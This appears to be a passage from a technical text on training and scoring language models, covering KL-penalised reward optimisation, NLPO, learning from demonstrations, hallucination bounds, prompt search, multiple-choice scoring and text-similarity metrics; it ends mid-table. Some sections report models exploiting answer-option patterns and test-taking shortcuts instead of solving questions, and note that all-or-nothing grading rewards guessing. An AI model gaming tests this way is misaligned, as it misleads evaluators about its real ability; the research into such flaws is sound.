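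The small vocabulary did help with less likely tokens. Yehudai and colleagues ranked the tokens by probability at 700,000 positions and recorded the rank of the right one. With the small vocabulary, the right token appeared less often at 83 of the first 100 ranks after reward training, which means it had moved up from many of them. With the large vocabulary, this happened at only two ranks. They then kept the large vocabulary but gave the final layer word representations from BERT, an earlier language model, so that similar words started with similar weights. This raised the result of reward training by 1.5 BLEU points on average.

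Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, also blamed the number of choices, in their case for unstable training. Their method, natural language policy optimisation (NLPO), stops the model from sampling unlikely tokens during training. At each step, the training program uses a recent copy of the policy to find the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and samples from the rest. The program updates the copy periodically, so the permitted tokens change as the model learns.

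Ramamurthy and colleagues found NLPO more stable across several writing tasks than proximal policy optimisation, the older method that GRPO simplifies. NLPO also scored better on automatic measures and in human evaluations. However, a correct token outside the mask's permitted set cannot appear in any sample, so it cannot earn a reward. Training can also succeed without masking, as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, which has no such mask.

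### Staying close to the original model

NLPO also used a more common method to keep the model close to text it already writes well, subtracting a penalty from the reward when the policy moved away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. When Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model without the penalty on a task that rewarded positive film reviews, it easily reached high rewards, but its text became less natural.

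Write x for the question, y for an answer, r(x, y) for the reward, π for the policy in training and π_ref for the original model. Training with the penalty tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the average is over answers from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

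π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The number Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best because substituting the formula into the objective gives β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

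For a spam filter, this calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose the original filter gives an email probabilities of 0.6 for "spam" and 0.4 for "not spam", the right label is "not spam", and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one. With β = 0.5, the right label has a weight of 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96 and the wrong one has a weight of 0.6. Their sum Z is 3.56, so the best policy gives "not spam" a probability of 0.83.

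For a language model, Z is a sum over every string it could write, and no computer can go through 10^94 of them. Training methods avoid calculating Z by sampling answers and adjusting the weights step by step, which moves the policy towards the optimum. Z also cancels out of a comparison between two answers to the same question, because it is the same for both.

A right-or-wrong reward makes the formula much simpler, because every right string gets the same boost. Z is then (1 − p) + p × e^(1/β), where p is the original model's chance of being right, and the best policy's chance of being right is

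p × e^(1/β) / Z

With β = 0.1, a model that starts at p = 0.001 has an optimum at about 0.96. The formula holds for any number of strings. The best policy also keeps the relative probabilities of the right answers, so if the original model wrote the teacher's sentence twice as often as Answer A, the best policy would too.

The optimum exists for any value of p, but it is hard to reach when p is very small because samples then give almost no information about it. Averaging exp(r/β) over answers from the original model gives an estimate of Z, whose true value in this example is about 23. A group of eight answers contains no right ones 99.2% of the time, and the estimate is then 1. If one of the eight is right, the estimate is about 2,750. The formula also assumes that the reward is accurate, since it boosts a wrong answer that the scorer accepts by the same factor as a right one.

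### Learning from one right answer out of many

Training a model on correct answers avoids the search, but each example shows only one of many correct answers. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes learning harder. In their basic case, a learner sees questions, each with one correct answer from a demonstrator, and must then answer new questions. Any correct answer counts, but the learner gets no feedback on its own answers.

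The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. It works well if the demonstrator's way of choosing among right answers belongs to a small known set of policies. For free text, that would mean modelling how particular people phrase things. Joshi and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the true reward function belongs to a known finite class R. Each function in R marks every possible answer to every question as right or wrong. The demonstrator can choose among the right answers in any way.

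They prove that maximum likelihood can then fail, even with two possible answers and two candidates. If the answers are 0 and 1, the strict candidate accepts only 0 and the lenient one accepts both. When the strict candidate is true, every demonstration is a 0, which both candidates accept. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others fits the data perfectly, because the lenient candidate allows it. If most questions are new, this policy is nearly always wrong.

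Maximum likelihood can still fail when each candidate is limited to one policy, which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that the candidate accepts. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers and the demonstrator always gives answer 1. Candidate A accepts answers 1 to 10, and candidate B, the true one, accepts answer 1 and answers 11 to 20. A's policy gives answer 1 a probability of 1/10, while B's gives it 1/11, so maximum likelihood selects A however many demonstrations there are. The resulting policy is right one time in ten, although repeating answer 1 would always have been right.

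These are artificial cases, and a neural network that had seen nothing but 0 would almost certainly answer 0 to the next question. What the proofs rule out is a general guarantee for likelihood based only on a small class of reward functions. Joshi and colleagues also built a learner that does have one. It works as follows:

1. Give every candidate in R a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the highest total weight among the candidates that accept it.
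3. When the demonstration arrives, set the weight of every candidate that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer. Leave the others unchanged.

The learner can double weights without knowing whether its answer was wrong, because the total weight never rises above its starting value, |R|. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the candidates that accept only the demonstration cannot have more weight than those that accept only the learner's answer. Step 4 doubles the weight of the first group, which adds no more than step 3 takes away by removing the second group.

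The true candidate always accepts the demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes, that weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes. With a million candidates, the limit is 19 mistakes, however many questions the learner sees. A simple majority vote among the remaining candidates, without the doubling, could make almost half a million mistakes in the worst case.

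Joshi and colleagues use this to show that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows with log |R|. It does not depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct. If the learner may give several answers and needs only one of them to be right, the limit on mistakes falls further, to six with eight answers per question and a million candidates.

*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) extended the method to infinite sets of correct answers. Here a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, and a generator must keep producing new strings from an unknown language while it sees other examples from it. If there is a finite number N of possible languages, a generator using this method makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. With two languages, it makes at most one mistake, though that mistake may come late.

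Having more possible answers does require more computation. In step 2, the learner has to find the best answer among all possible strings, and the proof assumes it can. The learner also has to store a weight for every candidate. If the candidates are the possible settings of a scoring network with N 32-bit weights, log₂ |R| is at most 32 × N, which is a reasonable measure of how much data such a network might need. But the learner would have to store up to 2^(32 × N) weights, one for each setting. The theorem shows that a large output space does not by itself require more examples, but it does not provide a practical way to train a language model.

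### Recognising a valid answer and producing one

A classifier can decide whether a proposed answer is valid, while a language model has to produce one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connected the two tasks with an inequality. They divide the plausible responses to a question c into a set of valid ones, V_c, and a set of wrong ones, E_c. They assume that the training data contain no errors and come from the same mix of questions as the test. Then

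err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ

On the left, err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong. err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "Is-It-Valid" test, in which half the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are wrong ones chosen uniformly at random. The model classifies a response as valid if it assigns that response a probability above 1/min |E_c|. The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. δ is the gap between the share of the model's own responses above the threshold and the share of training responses above it.

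The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. A wrong response above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/n in the model's output, where n is min |E_c|, but makes up at most 1/(2n) of the test for that question. Such responses therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the mistakes on the test are valid responses to which the model assigns too little probability. The share of the model's own responses that fall below the threshold is within δ of the share of training responses that do. A question has at most max |V_c| valid responses, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/n, so few of the model's responses there can be valid and the rest must be wrong.

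A question about a person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid to wrong responses is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model fails the validity test 10% of the time, its rate of wrong answers must be at least 19.5% minus δ. For a birthday that never appears in the training data, the model cannot tell the right date from the others.

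Kalai and colleagues use this to link errors to rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. As in Good–Turing estimation, facts that appear once stand in for those that never appear. The exact bound is 20% minus 2/min |E_c|, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ, where N is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million examples, the bound is about 18% minus δ.

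The inequality is less useful when there are many ways to say something true. If one question has 500 valid strings and another has only 1,000 plausible wrong ones, the fraction is 0.5, and a 10% failure rate on the validity test no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem for birthdays by assuming each date can be written in only one way.

The result for multiple choice shows the effect of a larger answer space most directly. With C options and one right answer, the model's error rate is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate that models of the same kind can achieve on the validity test. The multiplier is 1 for two options and 1.5 for four, and it never exceeds 2. Adding wrong options can make the validity test harder or easier, but apart from that effect, it can at most double the lower limit on errors.

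None of this makes errors inevitable. The term δ is usually small after pretraining, because a large δ would mean that simply rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its predictions. Later training can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of known answers could output "I don't know" for every other question and never be wrong. Whether a model learns to do this depends on the reward. If a right answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers in this all-or-nothing way. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

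### Searching over prompts

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and search for a better prompt, the instructions that come before each question. With these methods, a classification task and a writing task can have the same search space, because in both cases the method searches for instruction text.

Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025), in *PRL*, used reinforcement learning for this search. One language model writes several candidate prompts, and a second model with fixed weights answers a sample of training questions with each one. A prompt's score is its average reward on those questions, and GRPO uses the scores to update the model that writes the prompts. Both models started as the same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

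Only the answer reward changed from task to task. For classification, an answer earned one point for being a permitted label and another for being the right one. For summaries of chat conversations, the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human one. For sentence simplification, the reward was SARI, which compares the words the model added, deleted and kept with those in human simplifications.

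The search improved results on both classification and summarisation. Average accuracy on seven classification datasets was 82.1%, the highest of any method tested, compared with 75.6% and 78.3% for two sets of human-written prompts. On summaries, the ROUGE score for single words rose from 32.8 with a human-written prompt to 42.5, although a rival method called PromptAgent reached 44.6. Batorski and colleagues noticed that the classification prompts often came to include invented examples with their labels, while the summarisation prompts never did.

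The two gains show that the same search can work for both labels and free text, but they are in different units, so they do not show which task was easier. Higher accuracy means that the model chose the right label more often, whereas a higher ROUGE score means only that its summaries shared more words with the human ones. Averaging over many questions also helps with the problem of identical rewards, because two prompts rarely get the same average score, even when each answer is marked only right or wrong.

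## Replacing free text with fixed options

An older way to score a language model avoids judging free text altogether. The evaluator lists a few possible answers, one of them right, and the model has to pick one. For the ice question, the list might be:

- A. It is less dense than liquid water.
- B. It is colder than liquid water.
- C. It is more dense than liquid water.
- D. It has a smoother surface than liquid water.

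Multiple choice turns generation back into classification. Each question again has one correct answer, so a program can grade thousands of responses by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one, as it does with spam labels. Multiple choice is much more common in tests of language models than in everyday use. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown note in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) that multiple choice made up 66% of the tasks in Meta's announcement of its Llama 3.1 models, but only 7.2% of those in a collection of real user conversations.

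### Asking for a letter or comparing strings

Evaluators have two main ways to find out which option a model picks. In the first, the prompt shows the question and the lettered options and ends with "Answer:". A program then compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, or reads the letter the model writes.

In the second method, called cloze, the prompt contains only the question. The program calculates how likely the model is to continue with the full text of each option and picks the most likely one. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, which did much better with it than when answering by letter.

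The cloze method needs a separate run of the model for each option, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out. It also can't handle an option like "none of the above", because the model never sees the others. And it favours short options, since every extra token lowers the probability of a string. Two tokens with probability 0.3 give 0.09, while five tokens with probability 0.5 give 0.03. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens reverses that ranking. Dividing by the number of bytes is another common choice, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that it does not depend on how the model splits text into tokens.

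The choice of method can change a score a lot. Gu and colleagues found two published results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model scored 60.2% with the cloze method and 78.6% when it answered with a letter.

### When several strings express one idea

The cloze method has a subtler problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call "surface form competition". "Computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, but the model has to divide its probability between them. If only one of them is on the list, the score leaves out the probability of the other. The listed string with the highest probability may therefore not express the answer with the highest total probability across all its wordings.

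*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a small example. The question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and the model's vocabulary has only three words. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. The two correct words add up to 0.6, but "puppy" is not an option, so the program compares 0.3 with 0.4 and picks "cat".

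Holtzman and colleagues proposed to score each option by how much more likely the question makes it. They call this domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI):

score(option) = log [ P(option | question) / P(option | neutral prompt) ]

The neutral prompt is a short string, such as "the answer is:", that leads into the same kind of answer without asking anything. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 after the neutral prompt and 0.3 after the question, and gives "cat" 0.2 and 0.4. The program picks "dog" because the question tripled its probability but only doubled that of "cat".

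The formula never adds the probability of "puppy" to that of "dog". It picks "dog" here only because "dog" was also less likely than "cat" after the neutral prompt. If both had a probability of 0.2 after that prompt, the ratios would be 1.5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", and "cat" would still win. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) points out that the formula isn't guaranteed to pick the same option as adding up the probabilities of synonyms would, and that it penalises an option for being a popular answer to other questions.

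The results were mixed in practice. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on four tests, in percent.

| Test | Plain probability | Averaged per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

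PMI beat the other methods on most of the tests Holtzman and colleagues tried, but on HellaSwag it was almost 24 points worse than averaging. As a check, on a test about causes and effects, they scored the same sentence after each option instead of scoring the options themselves. With only one string to score, no other wording could compete, and all the methods did well.

### More probability on the options

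If unlisted strings compete with the listed options, an obvious remedy is to make the model put more of its probability on the list. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models. They first worked out that competition can change the answer only if the leftover probability, which is not on any listed option, is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the barking example, the leftover is 0.3 and the gap is 0.1, so competition could change the answer.

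When the prompt showed lettered options and one worked example, every model assigned nearly all its probability to the options. Accuracy did not always rise with that probability. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, two models trained only to predict text tended to be less accurate as they assigned more probability to the options (rank correlation −0.84). The correlation was at least 0.98 for the two strongest models, which were also trained to follow instructions.

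A model can put most of its probability on the allowed answers without ranking the right one highest. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the MMLU options without the question, the options received 67% of the probability on average, but accuracy was only about 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and the probability on the options by only 3. The PMI correction helped when the prompt left out the options, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models.

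### What current models do

As models improved, answer letters largely replaced the cloze method. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during training and found that it scored no better than chance with letters until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens. After that, it scored higher with letters than with the cloze method. The much larger Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with the cloze method.

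The cloze method is still useful early in training. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared test set-ups by whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. For 13 Finnish and Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters, the cloze method won 76% of its comparisons and letters won 20%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. PMI also became much less useful for distinguishing the larger models' scores from chance. Qian and colleagues call these differences suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

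Evaluators usually score finished assistants by reading their answers. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, compares option probabilities for models with no instruction training and has the others write their answers. Evaluators often have no alternative, because some companies do not reveal the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o3-mini among the models whose probabilities were unavailable.

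Even when the probabilities are available, they can mislead, because the assistant may be about to write something that is not on the list. On school maths problems, the instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 (*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, 2026). If that token begins an explanation, very little probability is left for the four letters.

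Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, show how a scoring program can miss that a model's answer isn't one of the fixed options. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B started by answering the quoted question. It gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The scoring program rescaled those five probabilities to add up to 1, so the result looked like a normal forecast.

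Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49, so they were no better than chance at predicting which questions the reader would get right. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised this to 0.62. Guo and colleagues recommend checking how much total probability the model gives the options before rescaling. A low total is a warning, but the score may still be useful. In a separate trivia experiment, rescaled scores based on very small probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.86.

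### Picking the answer without seeing the question

Even if a program reads the choice correctly, the options may give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used a benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they split the test set at random, trained on one half and tested on the other. Either way, the model had to use patterns that also held for options it had not seen in training.

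The last column of the table uses a formula from Raman and colleagues to correct for guessing. With k options, the formula is (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1), which gives 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score.

| Test | Chance | Accuracy from options only | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
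| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Some of the patterns are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro question about bacteria, the right option is much longer than the other nine. In another, about entropy, the right option is the only one without a unit. Attempts to remove such patterns have not worked well. The first version of TruthfulQA had four options, and the odd one out was often right, so a later version has two. GoldenSwag leaves out HellaSwag questions with problems like this, but the trained model did even better on it than on HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder MMLU, with ten options instead of four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to tell from the right ones.

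These figures are lower bounds on how separable the right and wrong options are, because another classifier might find patterns that this one missed. For two options in random order, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV) / 2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of pairs with the right answer first and that of pairs with it second. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An accuracy of 83% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.66, apart from sampling error in the test.

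The figures do not show how much of a model's ordinary score comes from patterns in the answer options. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options alone, and a model that is also given the question may not need those patterns.

Stronger models can also use the options in a more legitimate way, by inferring the question from them. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options without the questions. GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. In their written reasoning, three other models often tried to work out the missing question. When a model did this and picked the right option, its guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong one. This reasoning may not reflect how the models chose, although it passed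 three consistency checks.

Some of the reasoning was only test-taking strategy. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, picked the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, checks for such cases by taking a majority vote of three strong models that see only the options.

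### What fixed options are good for

Multiple choice measures how well a model recognises the right answer in a list that contains it. That is what matters if the real task is to send a customer's email to one of five departments. Multiple choice is a weaker test of whether the model could produce the answer itself. Chandak and colleagues explain that a program that can check any single answer can solve any multiple-choice question by checking each option. The reverse does not hold, because a program that only picks the best option can't tell when all of them are wrong.

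Raman and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-text answers from 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they wrote free answers. A program graded the free answers by comparing numbers and formulas, so part of the gap may come from correct answers that it failed to recognise. Picking the option nearest to a wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them.

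Multiple choice is still useful. Grading takes almost no computation and gives the same score every time on the same answers, and a model can't get a wrong answer accepted by wording it persuasively. The answer key may contain mistakes, but comparing letters doesn't add any. Chandak and colleagues prefer free answers because multiple choice agrees poorly with human grading, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice results too, since a model that does well only on free answers may be getting credit for wrong ones. Many questions also make no sense without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single answer, they discarded more than half.

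In tests by Chandak and colleagues, multiple choice cost at least as much as free-text answers graded by another language model, even though it was cheaper to grade. This was because models wrote longer responses when given options, often solving the problem first and then going through the list.

As a compromise, Raman and colleagues had the model reason before seeing the options and then pick a letter immediately. Scores from this method were a good guide to performance on free-text answers. The method does not work for models that always reason before replying, because they can reason about the options before choosing.

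## Measuring how similar an answer is to a reference text

A free answer to the ice question has no letter to compare, but a program can still calculate how similar its text is to the teacher's sentence. Researchers developed the best-known similarity measures for translation and summarisation, where they already had texts written by people. The measures need little computation and are repeatable, but they all assume that a better answer is more like the reference. That assumption fails for answers A and B, which makes them a useful test.

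In the calculations below, every program ignores case and punctuation, so the reference becomes the ten words "ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water".

### Counting shared words

The simplest measure is exact match:

exact match = 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string, otherwise 0

This rule is used to score spam labels. With free text, it works only if a question has very few correct answers, as when the answer is a name or a year.

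Token F1 gives partial credit. The program counts the words that the two texts share and compares that number with the length of each:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Answer A has 12 words and shares three of them with the reference ("water", "less" and "it"). Its precision is 0.25, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.27. Answer B has an F1 of 0.9. Word order has no effect on F1, so "Liquid water floats because it is less dense than ice" gets a 1.

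BLEU takes some account of order. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it in *BLEU* (2002) to give translation researchers a quick substitute for human judges. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n words in a row, for n from 1 to 4. The precision p_n is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Each n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. Without that limit, "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect p_1 against "The cat is on the mat", but with it p_1 is 2/7. The full formula is

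BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the answer and r is the length of the reference. If there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the answer.

In Answer B, changing "less" to "more" spoils one single word, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four. The answer is as long as the reference, so BP is 1, and the score is

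(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) = 0.1875^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

Answer A shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so p_2 is 0. Since the formula multiplies the precisions, the whole score is 0. Many programs avoid this by smoothing, which adds a little to the counts. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision except p_1 gives Answer A a score of 0.12 and Answer B a score of 0.70.

ROUGE is a family of measures for summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

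precision = LCS ÷ words in the answer

recall = LCS ÷ words in the reference

The usual version of ROUGE-L combines precision and recall in the same way as token F1. Answer A has "water", "less" and "it" in the reverse of the reference's order, so the longest common subsequence of the two texts is one word and the answer's ROUGE-L is 0.09.

The table adds three more answers to the original two. BLEU is without smoothing.

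| Answer | Right? | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen water weighs less per unit volume, so it stays on top. (A) | Yes | 0.27 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Less dense than liquid water. | Yes | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water. (B) | No | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Ice floats because it is not less dense than liquid water. | No | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
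| Liquid water floats because it is less dense than ice. | No | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

All three measures rank every wrong answer above every right one. The short right answer has perfect precision at all four n-gram lengths and loses points only for being short.

These answers are deliberately awkward examples, and Papineni and colleagues did not intend BLEU for scoring single sentences. They wrote that its scores need to match human judgement only when averaged over a large set of texts. A translator who writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but such mismatches should affect all the systems in a comparison about equally. In a test on 500 sentences, BLEU ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as human judges.

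Extra references can also raise an answer's score. The better of the two human translators scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. If the teacher also wrote "Frozen water weighs less than the same volume of liquid water", Answer A's BLEU would rise from 0 to 0.23, but Answer B would still get 0.66.

### Comparing vectors

Embedding measures try to give credit for different words with similar meanings. A sentence encoder converts the answer into a vector u and the reference into a vector v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

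cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score does not correspond to a count of words or facts.

BERTScore works token by token. The encoder gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it, and the program looks for the closest partner in the other text:

precision = average, over the answer's tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token

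recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine with any answer token

F1 then combines the two as before. "Frozen" can get some credit for being close to "ice", which should help Answer A. But Answer B still shares nine of its ten words with the reference. If those nine had a cosine of 1 with their matches in the reference, B would get at least 0.9 even if "more" scored 0. The surrounding words shift the vectors a little, so the real figure would differ somewhat.

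A negation or a changed number alters only about one token, so the longer the answer, the less it affects a score averaged over tokens. Hoche and colleagues found a similar weakness in sentence encoders when they changed only the key fact in an answer.

A similarity metric can also give high scores to almost any two pieces of English. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, had five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They compared each answer with people's replies to the same question, then with replies to a different question. The average BERTScore F1 was between 85.3% and 86.6% for the real pairs and 84.3% for the mismatched ones, so a score of 86% means little on its own. Cosine similarity separated them much better, at about 29% for the real pairs and 4.7% for the mismatched ones.

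Spotting an answer to the wrong question is an easy test, however, and cosine similarity did not separate the five models, whose average scores ranged only from 28.6% to 29.2%. BERTScore precision ranked the models largely by answer length. Qwen2.5-7B came first with an average of 12 words, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with 33. The largest gap between models was 0.63 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.09 after Krishnappa and colleagues removed the effect of length. The models may have been about equally good. No people rated the answers, but three language models acting as judges also found only small differences.

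*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic similarity measures with expert opinion. Experienced teachers read three comments on the same maths lesson or student essay and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the others. The measures were tested on how well they predicted those choices. The table shows the average Hellinger distance between predictions and choices, which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for none.

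| Measure | Maths lessons | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three comments | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Cosine similarity (OpenAI's ada encoder) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to pick the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

On the maths lessons, BLEU and the encoder did no better than giving each of the three comments an equal chance. Part of their gap with GPT-4.1 may come from how Nam and colleagues turned similarities into predictions. They calculated the chance that a comment was the odd one out by dividing the similarity of the other two by the sum of all three pairwise similarities. If the similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the correct comment gets a chance of only 0.4. A measure that was right every time by that margin would still have a distance of 0.61 from the judgements of teachers who all agreed. GPT-4.1 picked a comment directly, so it could put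 all its probability on one.

In another experiment, which does not depend on that conversion, they took the two maths comments with the lowest average similarity and rewrote them in a more formal style, keeping the content the same. Five encoders' similarity scores rose by 17% to 82%, while GPT-4.1's rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%. Two comments are a very small sample, but the result suggests that these encoders' scores depend on tone as well as ideas.

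Cosine similarity is still convenient as a training reward. In *OmniSapiens*, Ong, Boughorbel and colleagues (2026) trained one model on both labels and free text about human behaviour. They rewarded exact matches on tasks such as detecting sarcasm. For open questions, the reward was (cosine + 1) ÷ 2, so an unrelated answer with a cosine of 0 received 0.5, while a wrong label received nothing.

A language model then graded the free-text answers. After training, accuracy rose from 25% to 51% on questions about people's intentions and from 7% to 15% on non-verbal communication, but stayed at 25% on social reasoning. Ong and colleagues used the same reward for every training method they compared, so the results do not show whether another scorer would have worked better.

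### Learning the comparison from ratings

A program can also learn from examples which differences from a reference matter. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained such a scorer, PrefBERT, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. It has 150 million parameters, far fewer than most language models. Each of its 19,000 training examples contains a reference, an answer and a 1-to-5 rating of the answer, which Li and colleagues describe as human.

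The program joins the reference and the answer into one text, and the network converts it to a single vector h. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where training sets the weights w and the number b, along with the network's own weights. The target is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and training minimises the squared difference between the two. Because the network processes both texts together, it can in principle learn that swapping "less" for "more" matters in one sentence and not in another.

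Li and colleagues then used PrefBERT as a reward to train two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. The training prompts called for long answers, such as questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5.

| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
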